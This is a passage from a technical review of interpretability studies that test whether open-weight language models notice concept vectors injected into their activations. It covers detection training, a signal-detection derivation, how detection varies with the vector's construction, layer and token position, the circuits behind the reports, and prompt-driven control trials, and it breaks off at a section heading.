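The seven are open-weight chat models, including Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Fonseca Rivera and Africa froze the original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch off. They used mean-difference vectors for 500 concepts, including "apple", "hammer", "courage" and the Japanese word for mountain. They injected each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at a strength that varied between examples.

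| Training examples | Number | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| open questions about injected thoughts | 6,000 | half name the injected concept, half deny an injection |
| multiple-choice questions about injected thoughts | 828 | half pick the concept, half pick "none" |
| ordinary instructions without an injection | 6,828 | a normal reply |

The ordinary instructions are meant to preserve the model's general abilities. The test used 121 new concepts, including abstract nouns, verbs, words in 13 languages and specialised notations such as chess moves. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest detection rate, at 95.5 percent, and named the concept correctly in 71.2 percent of trials. None of the models reported an injection on a clean prompt, but the other models' detection rates varied widely. Llama-3-8B reached only 43 percent with the same training, and the researchers do not know why.

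The first version of the paper, from November 2025, covered one DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and 40 training concepts. Before training, it reported 1.2 percent of injections and gave false positives in 6.7 percent of normal trials. After training, it reported 95 percent of injections of new concepts and gave no false positives in 60 trials, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 6 percent. When the injection strength rose from 40 to 100, detection stayed at 95 percent, but the share of trials in which the model also named the concept fell from 85 to 55 percent. One of its wrong answers for "origami" was "lie", a concept from its training, much as untrained Qwen defaulted to "apple".

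### Why equal lengths are not equally detectable

The signal-to-noise ratio α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) measures how well an ideal observer could detect an injection. The derivation assumes that, without an injection, activations at a given position follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Adding αv shifts this distribution without changing its shape. An observer who knows v must then decide from one activation h whether αv was added.

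The observer can reduce h to a single score by measuring it along some direction w:

s = wᵀ(h − μ)

Without an injection, the score averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). An injection raises the average by αwᵀv. The useful quantity is the size of this shift relative to the natural spread:

αwᵀv / √(wᵀΣw)

Measuring along v itself is usually not the best choice, because v may include directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The ratio is largest for w = Σ⁻¹v, which gives less weight to those directions. With this w, the shift is αvᵀΣ⁻¹v and the spread is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so dividing one by the other gives

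α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Doubling the strength therefore doubles the ratio. Under these assumptions, the ratio is also the observer's d′, the sensitivity measure used earlier for yes-or-no answers.

In a hypothetical model with two dimensions, where natural activations have a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the formula reduces to √(a²/25 + b²) for an added vector (a, b). All three vectors below have length 5, and the last two columns apply if the observer sets the threshold halfway between the two averages.

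| Added vector | Ratio | Injections caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1.0 | 69% | 31% |
| (4, 3) | 3.1 | 94% | 6% |
| (0, 5) | 5.0 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

A trained model must detect new concepts without having the exact v. An observer who did not know the direction at all could only measure how far h lies from the average, after rescaling each direction by its natural spread. Without an injection, the square of that distance in n dimensions averages n and has a standard deviation of √(2n). The injection adds the square of the ratio. With 3,600 dimensions, a ratio of 5 adds 25 to a quantity whose natural standard deviation is about 85. This observer would find the injection nearly undetectable, while one who knew v would catch it 99.4 percent of the time. A detector therefore benefits from learning which directions to expect, even though it may then miss others.

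### Detection by vector construction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested the trained models on vectors built by other methods, all rescaled to the length of the mean-difference vector. For the methods that need several samples of a concept, the researchers used 17 prompts, such as "Define bread." and "Write a short story involving bread."

| Construction | Direction it finds | Cosine with the mean difference | Detection |
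|---|---|---|---|
| k-means centroids | from the centre of one cluster of activations to the centre of another | high | at least 67% |
| logistic regression | best separates concept from baseline, by a classifier | 0.856 | at least 67% |
| support vector machine | separates the two with the widest margin | high | at least 67% |
| ridge regression | predicts whether the concept is present | – | 64% |
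| principal component (PCA) | largest variation | 0.287 | 1% |
| independent component (ICA) | variation least like a bell curve | near zero | about 0% |
| linear discriminant (LDA) | separates the two relative to their natural spread | – | almost never |
| random direction | none | near zero | almost never |

The models also detected vectors based on the geometric median, a kind of average that outliers affect less. Across methods, the correlation between detection and the cosine was above 0.9.

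Classifier vectors resemble the training vectors because the first step in training a classifier already points close to the mean difference, as Im and Li (2025) showed in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Later steps can move away from it, by an amount that depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference and found an average cosine of 0.98 for compassion in a Qwen model but only 0.80 for honesty, where the two sets of activations overlapped more. The detector could therefore catch classifier vectors more easily for some concepts than for others.

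Principal components can miss the concept entirely. With the 17 prompts, the largest difference between activations may well be the difference between writing a story and giving a definition, so the vector labelled "bread" would mostly represent the type of request. Im and Li observed this kind of mismatch in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, where examples with and without a behaviour differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component. Principal components were also less effective for steering. When Im and Li steered the model towards answers that accept correction by humans, it gave such answers 90 percent of the time with the mean difference, 82 percent with a classifier vector, and 68 and 62 percent with two kinds of principal component.

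Some of the misses may therefore be less serious than they look. If the "bread" vector hardly represents bread, a model that denies having a thought about bread is nearly right. Fonseca Rivera and Africa matched the vectors' lengths but not their effects on the output, so the comparison does not distinguish a concept the model failed to notice from one the vector did not carry. Vectors made with the same general method can also differ in whether a model notices them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used principal components, taken from prompt pairs that differed mainly in the concept, and these made a Qwen model that had not been trained for detection more likely to answer "yes".

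### A direction detector, not a general alarm

If the models had learned to notice anything unusual, they should have reported random vectors too. The researchers count a denial as correct here, because a random vector contains no thought. But this means a model can reply "No injected thoughts detected" even when someone has just altered its activations.

The discriminant vectors are a clearer example. In theory, the method multiplies the difference between the two averages by Σ⁻¹, just as the ideal observer does to obtain w. In the two-dimensional example, a mean difference of (4, 3) becomes a vector of about (0.27, 4.99) when scaled to the same length, and the ratio rises from 3.1 to 5.0. The multiplication always favours directions with little natural variation, so with an accurate Σ the resulting vector is never harder for an ideal observer to spot than the mean difference. Yet the trained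 models almost never reported the discriminant vectors. In practice, 17 prompts give only a rough estimate of the covariance of thousands of dimensions, so the real vectors may be noisy versions of the ideal one. That noise could explain why the detector doesn't recognise them, but it would not make them resemble ordinary activations.

The trained model's failure to detect an injected state is therefore not evidence that the state is natural. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues applies to random vectors whether or not a model reports them. An outside observer with a good estimate of Σ might easily find vectors that the trained model misses, and so might a second detector trained on principal components.

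Hahami and colleagues found a similar gap when they changed the vectors used in training. Llama-1B reached an average accuracy of 14.9 percent on their ten-sentence task when trained with random noise, compared with 60.6 percent when trained with concept vectors. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the noise. Noise may also be harder to learn from, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison of ten constructions.

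The detector responds to vectors that point in different directions, such as those for "love" and "tornado". Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed the changes caused by different concepts through the upper layers of a trained 42-layer model and found that these changes gradually turned towards a shared direction, which favours "Yes" and "detect" over "No" at the output. A single linear transformation plus a constant, fitted on 140 training concepts, predicted the final change for new concepts with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the injected vector. Before this training, the model transformed the vectors in a similar way but towards a different direction, and inserting its version of the final change into the trained model did not produce a report. Training thus seems to have redirected a process the model already had. Vectors unlike those in training presumably end up pointing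 in a different direction.

The sharp divide between constructions may partly reflect injection strength. A principal-component vector with a cosine of 0.287 to the mean difference has 29 percent of its length in that direction. At strength 4, that component equals a mean-difference vector at a strength of only about 1.1, which may be too weak to trigger a report. Injecting principal components at three and a half times the usual length would raise that component to a strength of about 4. If the models then reported them, a threshold would explain much of the failure, although the extra length would also increase the disturbance in other directions.

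### Depth and token position

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested depth in two ways. In one experiment, they trained a separate detector at each depth. The version of Gemma trained at the lowest layer, a quarter of the way up the model, reported an injection in every trial without one, so its "yes" answers couldn't show whether anything had been injected.

In the other experiment, an appendix test of how well Gemma-2-9B's detection holds up when the injection moves, the failure at that depth took the opposite form. The model missed most injections:

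| Depth | Layer (of 42) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 12% |
| 50% | 21 | 88% |
| 67% | 28 | 91% |
| 83% | 35 | 87% |

Detection was thus nearly constant from the middle of the network to five-sixths of the way up. The trained detector was less sensitive to the choice of layer than untrained Claude, whose best layer depended on the task.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute the low-layer failure to the model not yet having formed the concepts at that point. This would explain why a model cannot name the concept, but it is less convincing for detection, because untrained Llama-3.1-8B was best at locating an altered sentence when the injection was at layers 2 to 4 of 32. The detector may instead have become tuned to the layer as well as to the direction. A vector added at layer 11 passes through 17 more layers before layer 28, and by then it may no longer resemble the vectors from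 training. This would fit the benefit that Hahami and colleagues saw from varying the layer during training, which also held for their larger Llama models (34.7 against 22.0 percent with 3 billion parameters, and 28.3 against 22.7 percent with 8 billion). However, tuning to the layer cannot fully explain the failure in Gemma, since training at the low layer itself produced a detector that always output yes.

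Which token received the vector made little difference to detection. Gemma detected 88 percent of injections at the first token, 93 percent at a middle token and 84 percent at the last, the position normally used in training. The same last-token setting gave 91 percent in the depth test, so gaps of this size probably do not mean that detection works better at the middle token. Although the detector hardly generalized to new vector directions, it did transfer to token positions not used in training. An injection at the first token can reach the answer through attention at every later position, which gives the model many opportunities to detect it.

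### When the prompt mentions another concept

Text about one concept can make it harder for a model to detect a different concept injected into its activations. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa opened the prompt with text about one concept and injected another, identification fell to 70 percent. Detection also fell, most of all with weak injections. It was 70 percent at a strength of 2 and 84 percent at 16. In one example, the prompt opened with affectionate text about cats, the researchers injected "dog", and the model replied that it detected no anomalies.

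The two concepts in that example are closely related, so it would be useful to test whether an unrelated one, such as "volcano", would have gone unnoticed as easily. If related text hides an injection better than unrelated text, the detector relies partly on a mismatch between concept and context, as some of Claude's replies also suggested. If the topic makes no difference, the text may be competing with the vector for the model's attention.

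A false suggestion about the injection misled the model less, at least in the published example. When the researchers injected "fear" and told the model they were injecting "joy", it replied that it detected fear. This question drew attention to the injection and named a concept to compare with it, whereas the text about cats gave the model an ordinary reason to represent animals.

### What detection training does not teach

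A model that reports injections reliably might have acquired a broader ability to monitor its own states. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this with Gemma-3-27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They injected concept vectors at layer 42 of 62, at the vectors' original length, and only while the model read the prompt. One trained adapter let the model report whether there was an injection, and another let it also name the concept.

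They separated the two questions because an untrained model reported injections less often when it had to answer only "yes" or "no" than when it could go on to describe the thought. This fits a concern that Lindsey tested in Claude, that the model may say "yes" only because doing so lets it mention the concept. They also varied the answers in the training prompts. Some prompts required "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a general preference for "yes" would not have helped.

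Both trained versions detected every injection of 50 new concepts and gave no false positives. The untrained model, even when prompted to answer briefly, reported an injection in 37.2 percent of trials with one and 75.4 percent of trials without one. The model trained only on detection named just 2.6 percent of the injected concepts, compared with none for the untrained model and 84.6 percent for the model also trained on naming. A model can therefore detect injections perfectly on this test with almost no access to their content, at least in a form it can put into words.

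Thompson and colleagues then asked about the concept's properties instead of its name. When asked whether the concept was living or non-living, the detection-trained model said "living" for popes and husbands, but also for concrete, symbols and spears, as did the untrained model. Training the model to name concepts did not clearly help with questions about properties either, although these tests covered only six concepts each. Neither kind of training significantly changed how strongly the model represented a concept when told to think about it while copying a sentence.

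They also checked whether the presence of a vector made the trained models answer yes to unrelated questions. It often did in the versions with the smallest adapters, and less often in the larger one they chose for the main tests. A model can therefore detect vectors perfectly, with no false positives, and still be somewhat biased toward answering yes when a vector is present.

In a test by Fonseca Rivera and Africa on factual questions, every detection-trained model gave the wrong answer that the vector steered towards more often than its original version did, so detection did not make the models resistant to steering.

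Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The poor transfer from detection to naming supports this warning. Similar processing in the original model suggests that training did not have to build the mechanism from nothing, but the model still learned from examples of one kind of vector to link that processing to a correct report.

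## The circuits that notice an injection and locate its token

Several models report injections without being trained to, so they must already contain some mechanism that turns an added vector into a "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* searched for this mechanism in Gemma-3-27B, using the injected-thought prompt. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a different task in three smaller models, which had to identify which of ten tokens had received the vector.

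### Which concepts Gemma reports

The Gemma study injected each of 500 concepts, Lindsey's 50 and 450 more, 100 times at layer 37 and strength 4. The strength multiplies the raw concept vector, which is about 4,700 long on average, so a typical injection adds a vector of length 18,700. Gemma reported an injected thought in 38 percent of these trials and in none of the trials without an injection. This zero false-positive rate holds only for the trial numbers the researchers used in the prompt, 1 to 10. When the prompt contained "Trial 30" instead, Gemma reliably reported a thought about apples that nobody had injected.

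The average was 38 percent, but the rate varied widely by concept. Gemma reported 55 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never reported 63 others. Garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions were among the easiest. The concepts it never reported include abstract ones such as irony and karma, but also concrete ones such as pillows, silk and mirrors. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, so the concepts that go unreported probably differ between models.

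A vector can shape the reply even when the model doesn't report it. Under the "irony" vector, Gemma denied having an injected thought, then remarked that the question made it feel like a character in a philosophical joke. Under "mirrors", it denied one and then discussed the limits of self-perception. The researchers suggest that in the irony case the model treats the concept as a natural continuation of its own reasoning. Both concepts suit a conversation about self-examination, as secrecy suited the same prompt in Claude. But a good fit can't fully explain the denials, because Gemma never reported silk either, and silk has no obvious connection with the prompt.

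### What makes a vector register

The researchers divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32 percent, giving 242 detected and 258 undetected concepts. They chose this threshold because a linear classifier could best tell the two resulting groups of vectors apart. The classifier correctly sorted about 76 percent of the vectors it was not trained on, so a vector's direction partly predicts whether Gemma will report it.

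The dullest explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes the model say yes. In its simplest form, the model would report a vector v whenever

v · d > τ

where d is that direction, with length 1, and τ is a positive threshold. To test this, the researchers took d to be the difference between the average detected vector and the average undetected one, and split each concept vector into two parts:

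v = (v · d) d + r

The first part is the component of v along d, and r is the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time with the corresponding part of a random concept from the other group.

| Concepts | Detection with own vector | Amount along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| detected group | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| undetected group | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter about equally. If only the amount along d mattered, the first exchange would swap the two groups' detection rates and the second would change nothing. Detection could have fallen in the detected group simply because a mixture of two concepts is a poor vector, but that would not explain why mixing made the undetected concepts easier to notice.

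A second test used opposite directions. If v · d is above τ, then −v · d is below −τ, so the simple rule can never detect both a vector and its reverse. The researchers injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and its reverse, B − A. Gemma detected both directions in 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, compared with 3.2 percent of pairs of undetected concepts. A rule that responded to large values of v · d of either sign could detect both directions, but the exchanges show that no rule based on d alone would be enough. The result also agrees with Lindsey's finding that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals in Claude.

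The direction d seems to separate confident factual content from uncertainty. The logit lens links one end to words such as "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous". Prompts about code, science and concrete objects fall on the detected side, while self-correction and questions about the model's identity fall on the other. The researchers propose that strongly factual concepts stand out more when injected out of context. This would fit the prompt, which asks the model an uncertain question about itself. Longer vectors were, if anything, slightly harder to detect (correlation −0.15), so vector length explains little.

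### How an injection silences the default "no"

To find the responsible parts of the network, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. Layer 45 also mattered most when they injected at layer 29 instead of 37, so the critical layer did not change with the injection layer. Replacing the attention output of any one layer made little difference.

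They then examined the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP using a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature adds a multiple of its own direction w to the residual stream, so its direct push on the answer is

push = activation × w · (u_Yes − u_No)

where u_Yes and u_No are the directions that the output step uses to score the two words. A negative value favours "No". The researchers selected the 200 features with the most negative values and called them gates. In ordinary text, the strongest gate, in layer 45, is active just before an emphatic refusal, as in "can't say no". In the experiment it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection grows in either direction.

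Returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When the researchers instead gave the gates their activity under injection without adding the vector, Gemma reported an injected thought in up to 25.1 percent of trials. The 200 features that most favour "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. Gemma therefore seems to answer "yes" largely because the push towards "no" has weakened.

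A gate cannot produce this pattern alone. As the injection strength α changes, the activity of a single transcoder feature can rise or it can fall, but it cannot peak at zero and fall on both sides. It needs earlier features that respond to the two directions separately and subtract from it. In a simplified version with one earlier feature for each direction,

gate = max(0, c − max(0, kα) − max(0, −kα)) = max(0, c − k|α|)

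If c is 8 and k is 2, the gate's activity is 8 without an injection, 4 at a strength of 2 or −2, and 0 at a strength of 4 or −4.

The researchers call the earlier features evidence carriers. They are most common in layer 38, just above the injection, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. Some depend on the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite" and one for astronomy that responds to "constellations". Others respond to many concepts and are associated with interjections and informal turns of phrase. When the researchers removed the carriers' response to the injection, the activity of the strongest gate roughly doubled. The same intervention lowered detection from 38.6 to 13.8 percent, but only after they had applied it to 441,000 features, so no small group of carriers is essential. (In trained detectors, the effects of different concepts also converge,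 there by turning towards a shared direction.)

The carriers also respond to concepts that Gemma doesn't detect. Gemma never reported "monuments", yet that vector suppressed the strongest gate, though less than the vectors Gemma did report. When Gemma denies an injection, the disturbance may therefore have been too weak to turn off the gates. But the strongest gate's activity has a correlation of only −0.23 with detection, so it explains little of the difference between concepts.

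### Why naming the concept takes other parts

Returning the gates to normal removed about three-quarters of Gemma's detections but reduced forced identification much less. In forced identification, the researchers prefill the model's claim to have detected a thought. The model still named the concept in 46.2 percent of trials, down from 57.7 percent. Removing the carriers' response lowered this figure further, to 38.3 percent, as expected if some carriers hold information about the concept. Detection and naming therefore share some early features but depend on different later parts of the model.

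The layer sweep also supports this. Detection is best for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification keeps improving towards the late layers. Gemma tends to be best at naming the concepts it detects best only when they are injected in the middle-to-late layers.

A vector injected at a late layer can still raise the score of its word, but detection needs enough layers above the injection for carriers to respond and then suppress the gates. A vector injected above layer 45 is too late to affect the strongest gate while the model processes that token. A similar circuit in Opus 4.1 would explain its failures at late layers.

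### Where the gates come from

Base Gemma has only a weak version of the gate pattern, and no single layer matters for its answers in the way layer 45 does after training. To see when detection appears, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B at the training stages its developers have published. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there was none. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the false positive rate was close to zero and the detection rate was 9.8 points higher.

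The researchers reproduced the change with 5,000 such pairs, and found that training on pairs from any one subject, including code or mathematics, produced some detection. When they shuffled which reply counted as preferred, the benefit almost vanished. It is still unclear why learning to prefer one reply to another produces gates that an injection can suppress.

Later training also suppresses detection. At strength 2, Gemma reported 10.8 percent of injections. When the researchers removed the direction that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, this rose to 63.8 percent, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They also found improvements in four other models, testing injections at layers 30 to 70 percent of the way up. Removing a random direction of matched size generally gave no improvement. This is the study's only control with random directions, and it doesn't show how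 Gemma would respond to an injected random vector.

A single trained vector, added permanently at layer 29, raised Gemma's detection of new injected concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false positives. But it also made Gemma worse at recognising words that someone else had written into its replies. The model identified 16.1 percent of these prefilled replies as foreign, down from 36.3 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to a more assertive style, in which the model claims any reply as its own.

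### One altered token among ten

Zou and colleagues gave the model a list of ten labelled words and told it that a researcher might have added a vector at one of them. The model had to answer with that word's label or with "none". The text was the same with and without the injection, and only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not use its own output as a clue. The labels were digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled. These are averages over the six versions, with layers numbered from zero:

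| Model | Injection layer | Relative strength | Names the right token | Names any token | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 36 | 3 | 54% | 62% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 32 | 6 | 44% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 of 48 | 5 | 66% | 76% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Llama's result is the weakest evidence of detection, because Llama often named a token when nothing had been injected. With shuffled digits, it correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of trials without an injection.

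These injections are very large. At a relative strength of 5, a vector perpendicular to the activation turns it by 79 degrees, compared with 11 degrees at the strength of 0.2 that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used in Gemma-3-27B. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy, then kept the 300 words from each model's vocabulary that worked best, so the averages are not typical of concepts in general. With ordered digits, a sample of low-ranking words scored 2 percent in Qwen, 21 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Gemma.

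### Gate heads and router heads

To find out which attention heads produce the answer, Zou and colleagues copied head outputs between two runs of the same prompt, one with an injection and one without. They copied the outputs at the last prompt token, just before the model answers. They searched the middle layers and selected groups of 32 heads, 3 to 4 percent of each model's total, that together most affected whether the model named any token. They call these gate heads.

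| Model | "None" after an injection | Same, gate heads reset to normal | Names a token without an injection | Same, gate heads copied from an injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 82% | 11% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 61% | 37% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 81% | 12% | 63% |

The search picked these heads for their effect, so some effect is unsurprising. But the results in the table come from concepts and words that the search did not use, and random groups of the same number of heads from the same layers had less effect.

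In slightly higher layers, one or two heads in each model, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, strongly influence which token the model names. When there is an injection, these heads attend more to the token after the altered one, which is nearly always the word "TOKEN" that introduces the next item on the prompt's list. That token can attend to the altered one before it, so information about the injection has moved forward one position. The repeated word may also make the disturbance easier to find, since the model can compare near-identical tokens, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

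They tested whether the router heads' attention controls the answer by injecting at one position and forcing these heads to attend only to the token after a different candidate. Qwen then named that different candidate in 63 percent of trials and the one with the injection in 2 percent. The figures for Llama were 70 and 4 percent. Gemma's answers followed the heads less closely, at 36 and 28 percent. A model can thus report that something was injected but place it at a token that received nothing.

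In a further test, they took a run without an injection and copied in the gate heads from an injection at one position and the router heads from an injection at another. All three models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in at most 5 percent. But when the router heads carried a location and the gate heads were in their normal state, the models usually answered "none". The two groups' roles are not fully separate, because resetting only the router heads also made "none" somewhat more common.

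### Why the heads respond to some concepts more than others

Writing Δ for a change caused by the injection, the change in a head's attention score at position t is

Δs_t = (ΔK_t · q + K_t · Δq) / √d

Here K_t is the normal key, q is the query during the injection and d is the number of dimensions in the head. The first term measures how well the altered key matches the query. Removing this term from the gate heads reduced accuracy on the best concepts by 4 to 25 percentage points, while removing the second term reduced it by 1 to 5 points.

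A strong match could come from a large change in the keys or from a change in a direction that aligns better with the query. The main component of the key changes was only 1.1 to 1.2 times larger for high-accuracy concepts than for low-accuracy ones, but its match with the query was 1.2 to 1.8 times stronger. The resulting rise in the score at the right position was 1.8 to 5.3 times larger. Injections of the same size can therefore draw very different amounts of attention from the heads, depending on their direction.

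The values that the heads then copy show a similar pattern. When Zou and colleagues removed the five largest components of the value changes from the gate heads' output, accuracy on the best concepts fell from 84 to 14 percent in Gemma and from 48 to 5 percent in Qwen. It fell only from 69 to 57 percent in Llama, so Llama must also use other routes.

### The concept's word in the text

To test whether an injected concept attracts attention just as an unexpected word would, Zou and colleagues replaced one word in the list with the name of the concept, without changing the activations. A model that reacted to the concept regardless of its source should have named that position. Across the three models and six sets of labels, this happened in only 1 to 11 percent of trials, and the range was almost the same when the replacement was a random word.

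The highest rates came from Llama with shuffled digits, where chance explains most of the result. Llama named some token in 87 percent of unaltered trials with those labels, so it would pick the right one almost 9 percent of the time by chance. With ordered digits, chance would give about 3 percent, but Llama reached more than 9 percent for both concept words and random ones. Llama may therefore falsely pick a replaced word in a few trials, whether or not the word names the concept.

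The models did not generally mistake a concept in the text for an injected one. But the comparison is uneven, because the injected vector was three to six times as long as the activation it was added to, while a written word produces activations of ordinary size. An extra word is also hardly unexpected in a list without a theme. Zou and colleagues conclude that the wording alone does not explain the effect. They do not rule out that the models detect unusual activations, and they count such detection as a possible first stage of introspection, though Singh and colleagues object to this reading.

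### Random directions of the same length

Zou and colleagues also injected 600 random vectors at the layers and relative strengths they had used for concepts. With ordered digits, Qwen named the right token in 0.8 percent of trials with random vectors and 48 percent with concept vectors, Llama in 6.7 and 72 percent, and Gemma in 0 and 84 percent. Random vectors also didn't make the models more likely to name a token at all. A large disturbance is therefore not enough to produce a report, and Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general detector of unusual states.

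However, the random vectors did affect which tokens Qwen and Llama named. Each vector was injected at all ten positions in turn, so 10 percent of the tokens a model named should have been correct if the injection had no influence. The published rates imply that about 25 percent were correct in Qwen, 27 percent in Llama and none in Gemma. In Qwen and Llama, some information about the injection's location may have reached the answer without changing the gate heads enough to produce more reports.

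The selection of concepts may also exaggerate the contrast between concept vectors and random ones. Zou and colleagues kept the concept vectors that worked best but did not select among the random vectors. Qwen's low-ranking concepts, at 1.7 percent, did barely better than random vectors, although Llama's and Gemma's did clearly better.

It is also uncertain how much meaning the successful vectors carry. In Llama and Gemma, Zou and colleagues extracted them after the first layer, from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every concept. The vectors for two concepts can therefore differ only because of what one round of attention has brought to that token. The models may be responding to directions that their first layer normally uses, whether or not those directions yet represent a concept such as "bread".

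### Where the two accounts meet

Both studies separate the decision to report an injection from the details reported, such as the concept's name or its location. In both, resetting a group of components to its normal state makes the model deny an injection, although some information about the injection remains. But the studies use "gate" differently. The gate features in Gemma-3-27B promote "No" and become less active under injection. Zou and colleagues define gate heads only by the effect of swapping their outputs, regardless of whether their activity rises or falls.

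The studies disagree most clearly about attention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that none of the 50 attention heads most closely linked to the answer helped to separate detected concepts from undetected ones. The last prompt token attended more to the injected tokens as injection strength increased, whether or not the concept was detected. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, could largely stop the reports by resetting 32 heads.

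Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. To locate an altered word, a model has to carry information from that word to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. In the injected-thought experiment, the vector may already be present where the answer begins, so the MLPs there can respond to it directly. Differences in method may also matter. The Gemma study replaced attention one layer at a time, which could miss heads in different layers that compensate for one another, while Zou and colleagues changed heads in several layers together. They did not study MLPs, and they point out that transcoders only approximate the network's computation. Resetting heads across many layers of Gemma-3-27B during the injected-thought task would show whether attention matters in that task.

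The heads also help explain why locating an injection requires an early layer. In the ten-sentence task of Hahami and colleagues, the same Llama-3.1-8B failed when the vector was added at layer 11 or above. Its gate heads are in layers 13 to 16 and its router head is in layer 17. A vector added at layer 11 has few layers in which to affect the following tokens before those heads act, and one added above layer 17 comes too late to affect the heads.

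The match is imperfect, since in the five-sentence version the logit lens already gave mostly right answers at layer 12, below the router head. Hahami and colleagues found that 59 percent of Llama's 1,024 heads shifted attention towards the altered sentence more often than chance. Zou and colleagues found only one head whose replacement greatly reduced accuracy, so most heads that respond to an injection probably have little effect individually on what the model reports.

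## Injected concepts compared with concepts planted by the prompt

Gemma, Qwen and Llama all have circuits that turn an injected vector into a report. These models might also give the same report when the prompt merely makes a concept prominent. Most experiments so far cannot rule this out because they compare injected trials only with normal ones. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the user's message, rather than an injected vector, pushes the model towards a concept.

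### A trial that separates two explanations

An injected trial makes both "my state is unusual" and "my activations were altered" true. The added trial, which Singh and colleagues call the gaslight condition, makes only the first true:

| Trial | "My state is unusual" | "My activations were altered" |
|---|---|---|
| normal | false | false |
| injected | true | true |
| prompt-driven | true | false |

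In a prompt-driven trial, the user's message opens with 20 sentences about one concept, such as "You can't stop thinking about olives" and "The answer to everything is olives". The usual explanation of the experiment follows, and the message ends with "Trial 1: What do you detect?" Injected trials use the same explanation, question and list of concepts, but leave out the 20 sentences.

The two conditions are therefore matched in content, as Ferrara points out, but not in strength. Singh and colleagues did not measure how strongly the model represents olives in each condition, and twenty insistent sentences may make the concept more or less prominent than a vector does. How insistent the prompt is probably matters, since the models in Zou and colleagues' study seldom reported an injection when the concept appeared only as a single word in a list.

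Singh and colleagues asked the model about the source in two ways. In one version, it could answer only that there was an injection or that there was none. In the other, it could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and a control trial, each of which would occur a third of the time according to the prompt. The model had to begin its answer with the number of its choice, and the order of the options was random, so a bias toward one digit could not produce the results. Each version had two wordings, a single instruction and a short conversation in which the model had already replied "Ok".

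### Vectors from the word itself, added near the bottom

To build a vector for olives, Singh and colleagues gave the model the request "tell me something about olives" and recorded the activation at the word "olives", whereas Lindsey had recorded it at the last token before the reply. They then subtracted the average activation over all their concepts and scaled the result to length 1, except in Gemma, where they kept the original length because Gemma's activations are very long.

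They added the vector to every token of "Trial 1: What do you detect?" and stopped before the reply, since continuing made the output unintelligible. In Gemma they continued into the reply, because injecting at the prompt alone had no effect even on neutral requests. They searched over layers and strengths and reported the setting with the most accurate answers:

| Model | Layers searched | Best with two answers | Best with three answers |
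|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 to 79 of 80 | layer 2, strength 2 | layer 2, strength 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 to 27 of 32 | layer 2, strength 4 | layer 4, strength 4 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 2 to 31 of 64 | layer 4, strength 1 | layer 8, strength 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2 to 48 of 62 | layer 8, strength 2.5 | layer 2, strength 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2 to 79 of 80 | layer 2, strength 1 | layer 2, strength 8 |

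All of these layers are in the lowest 13 percent of the network, far below the two-thirds depth that worked best in Claude. In experiments by Hahami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B also needed an early injection to locate the altered sentence.

The search may also have favoured low layers. In every model except Gemma, a strength of 8 means a vector of length 8 at every layer, however long the activations are, so the search may never have tried a relatively strong injection at higher layers. This does not explain the result in Gemma, whose raw concept vectors grow with depth as the activations do.

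### When the model can answer only "injected" or "not injected"

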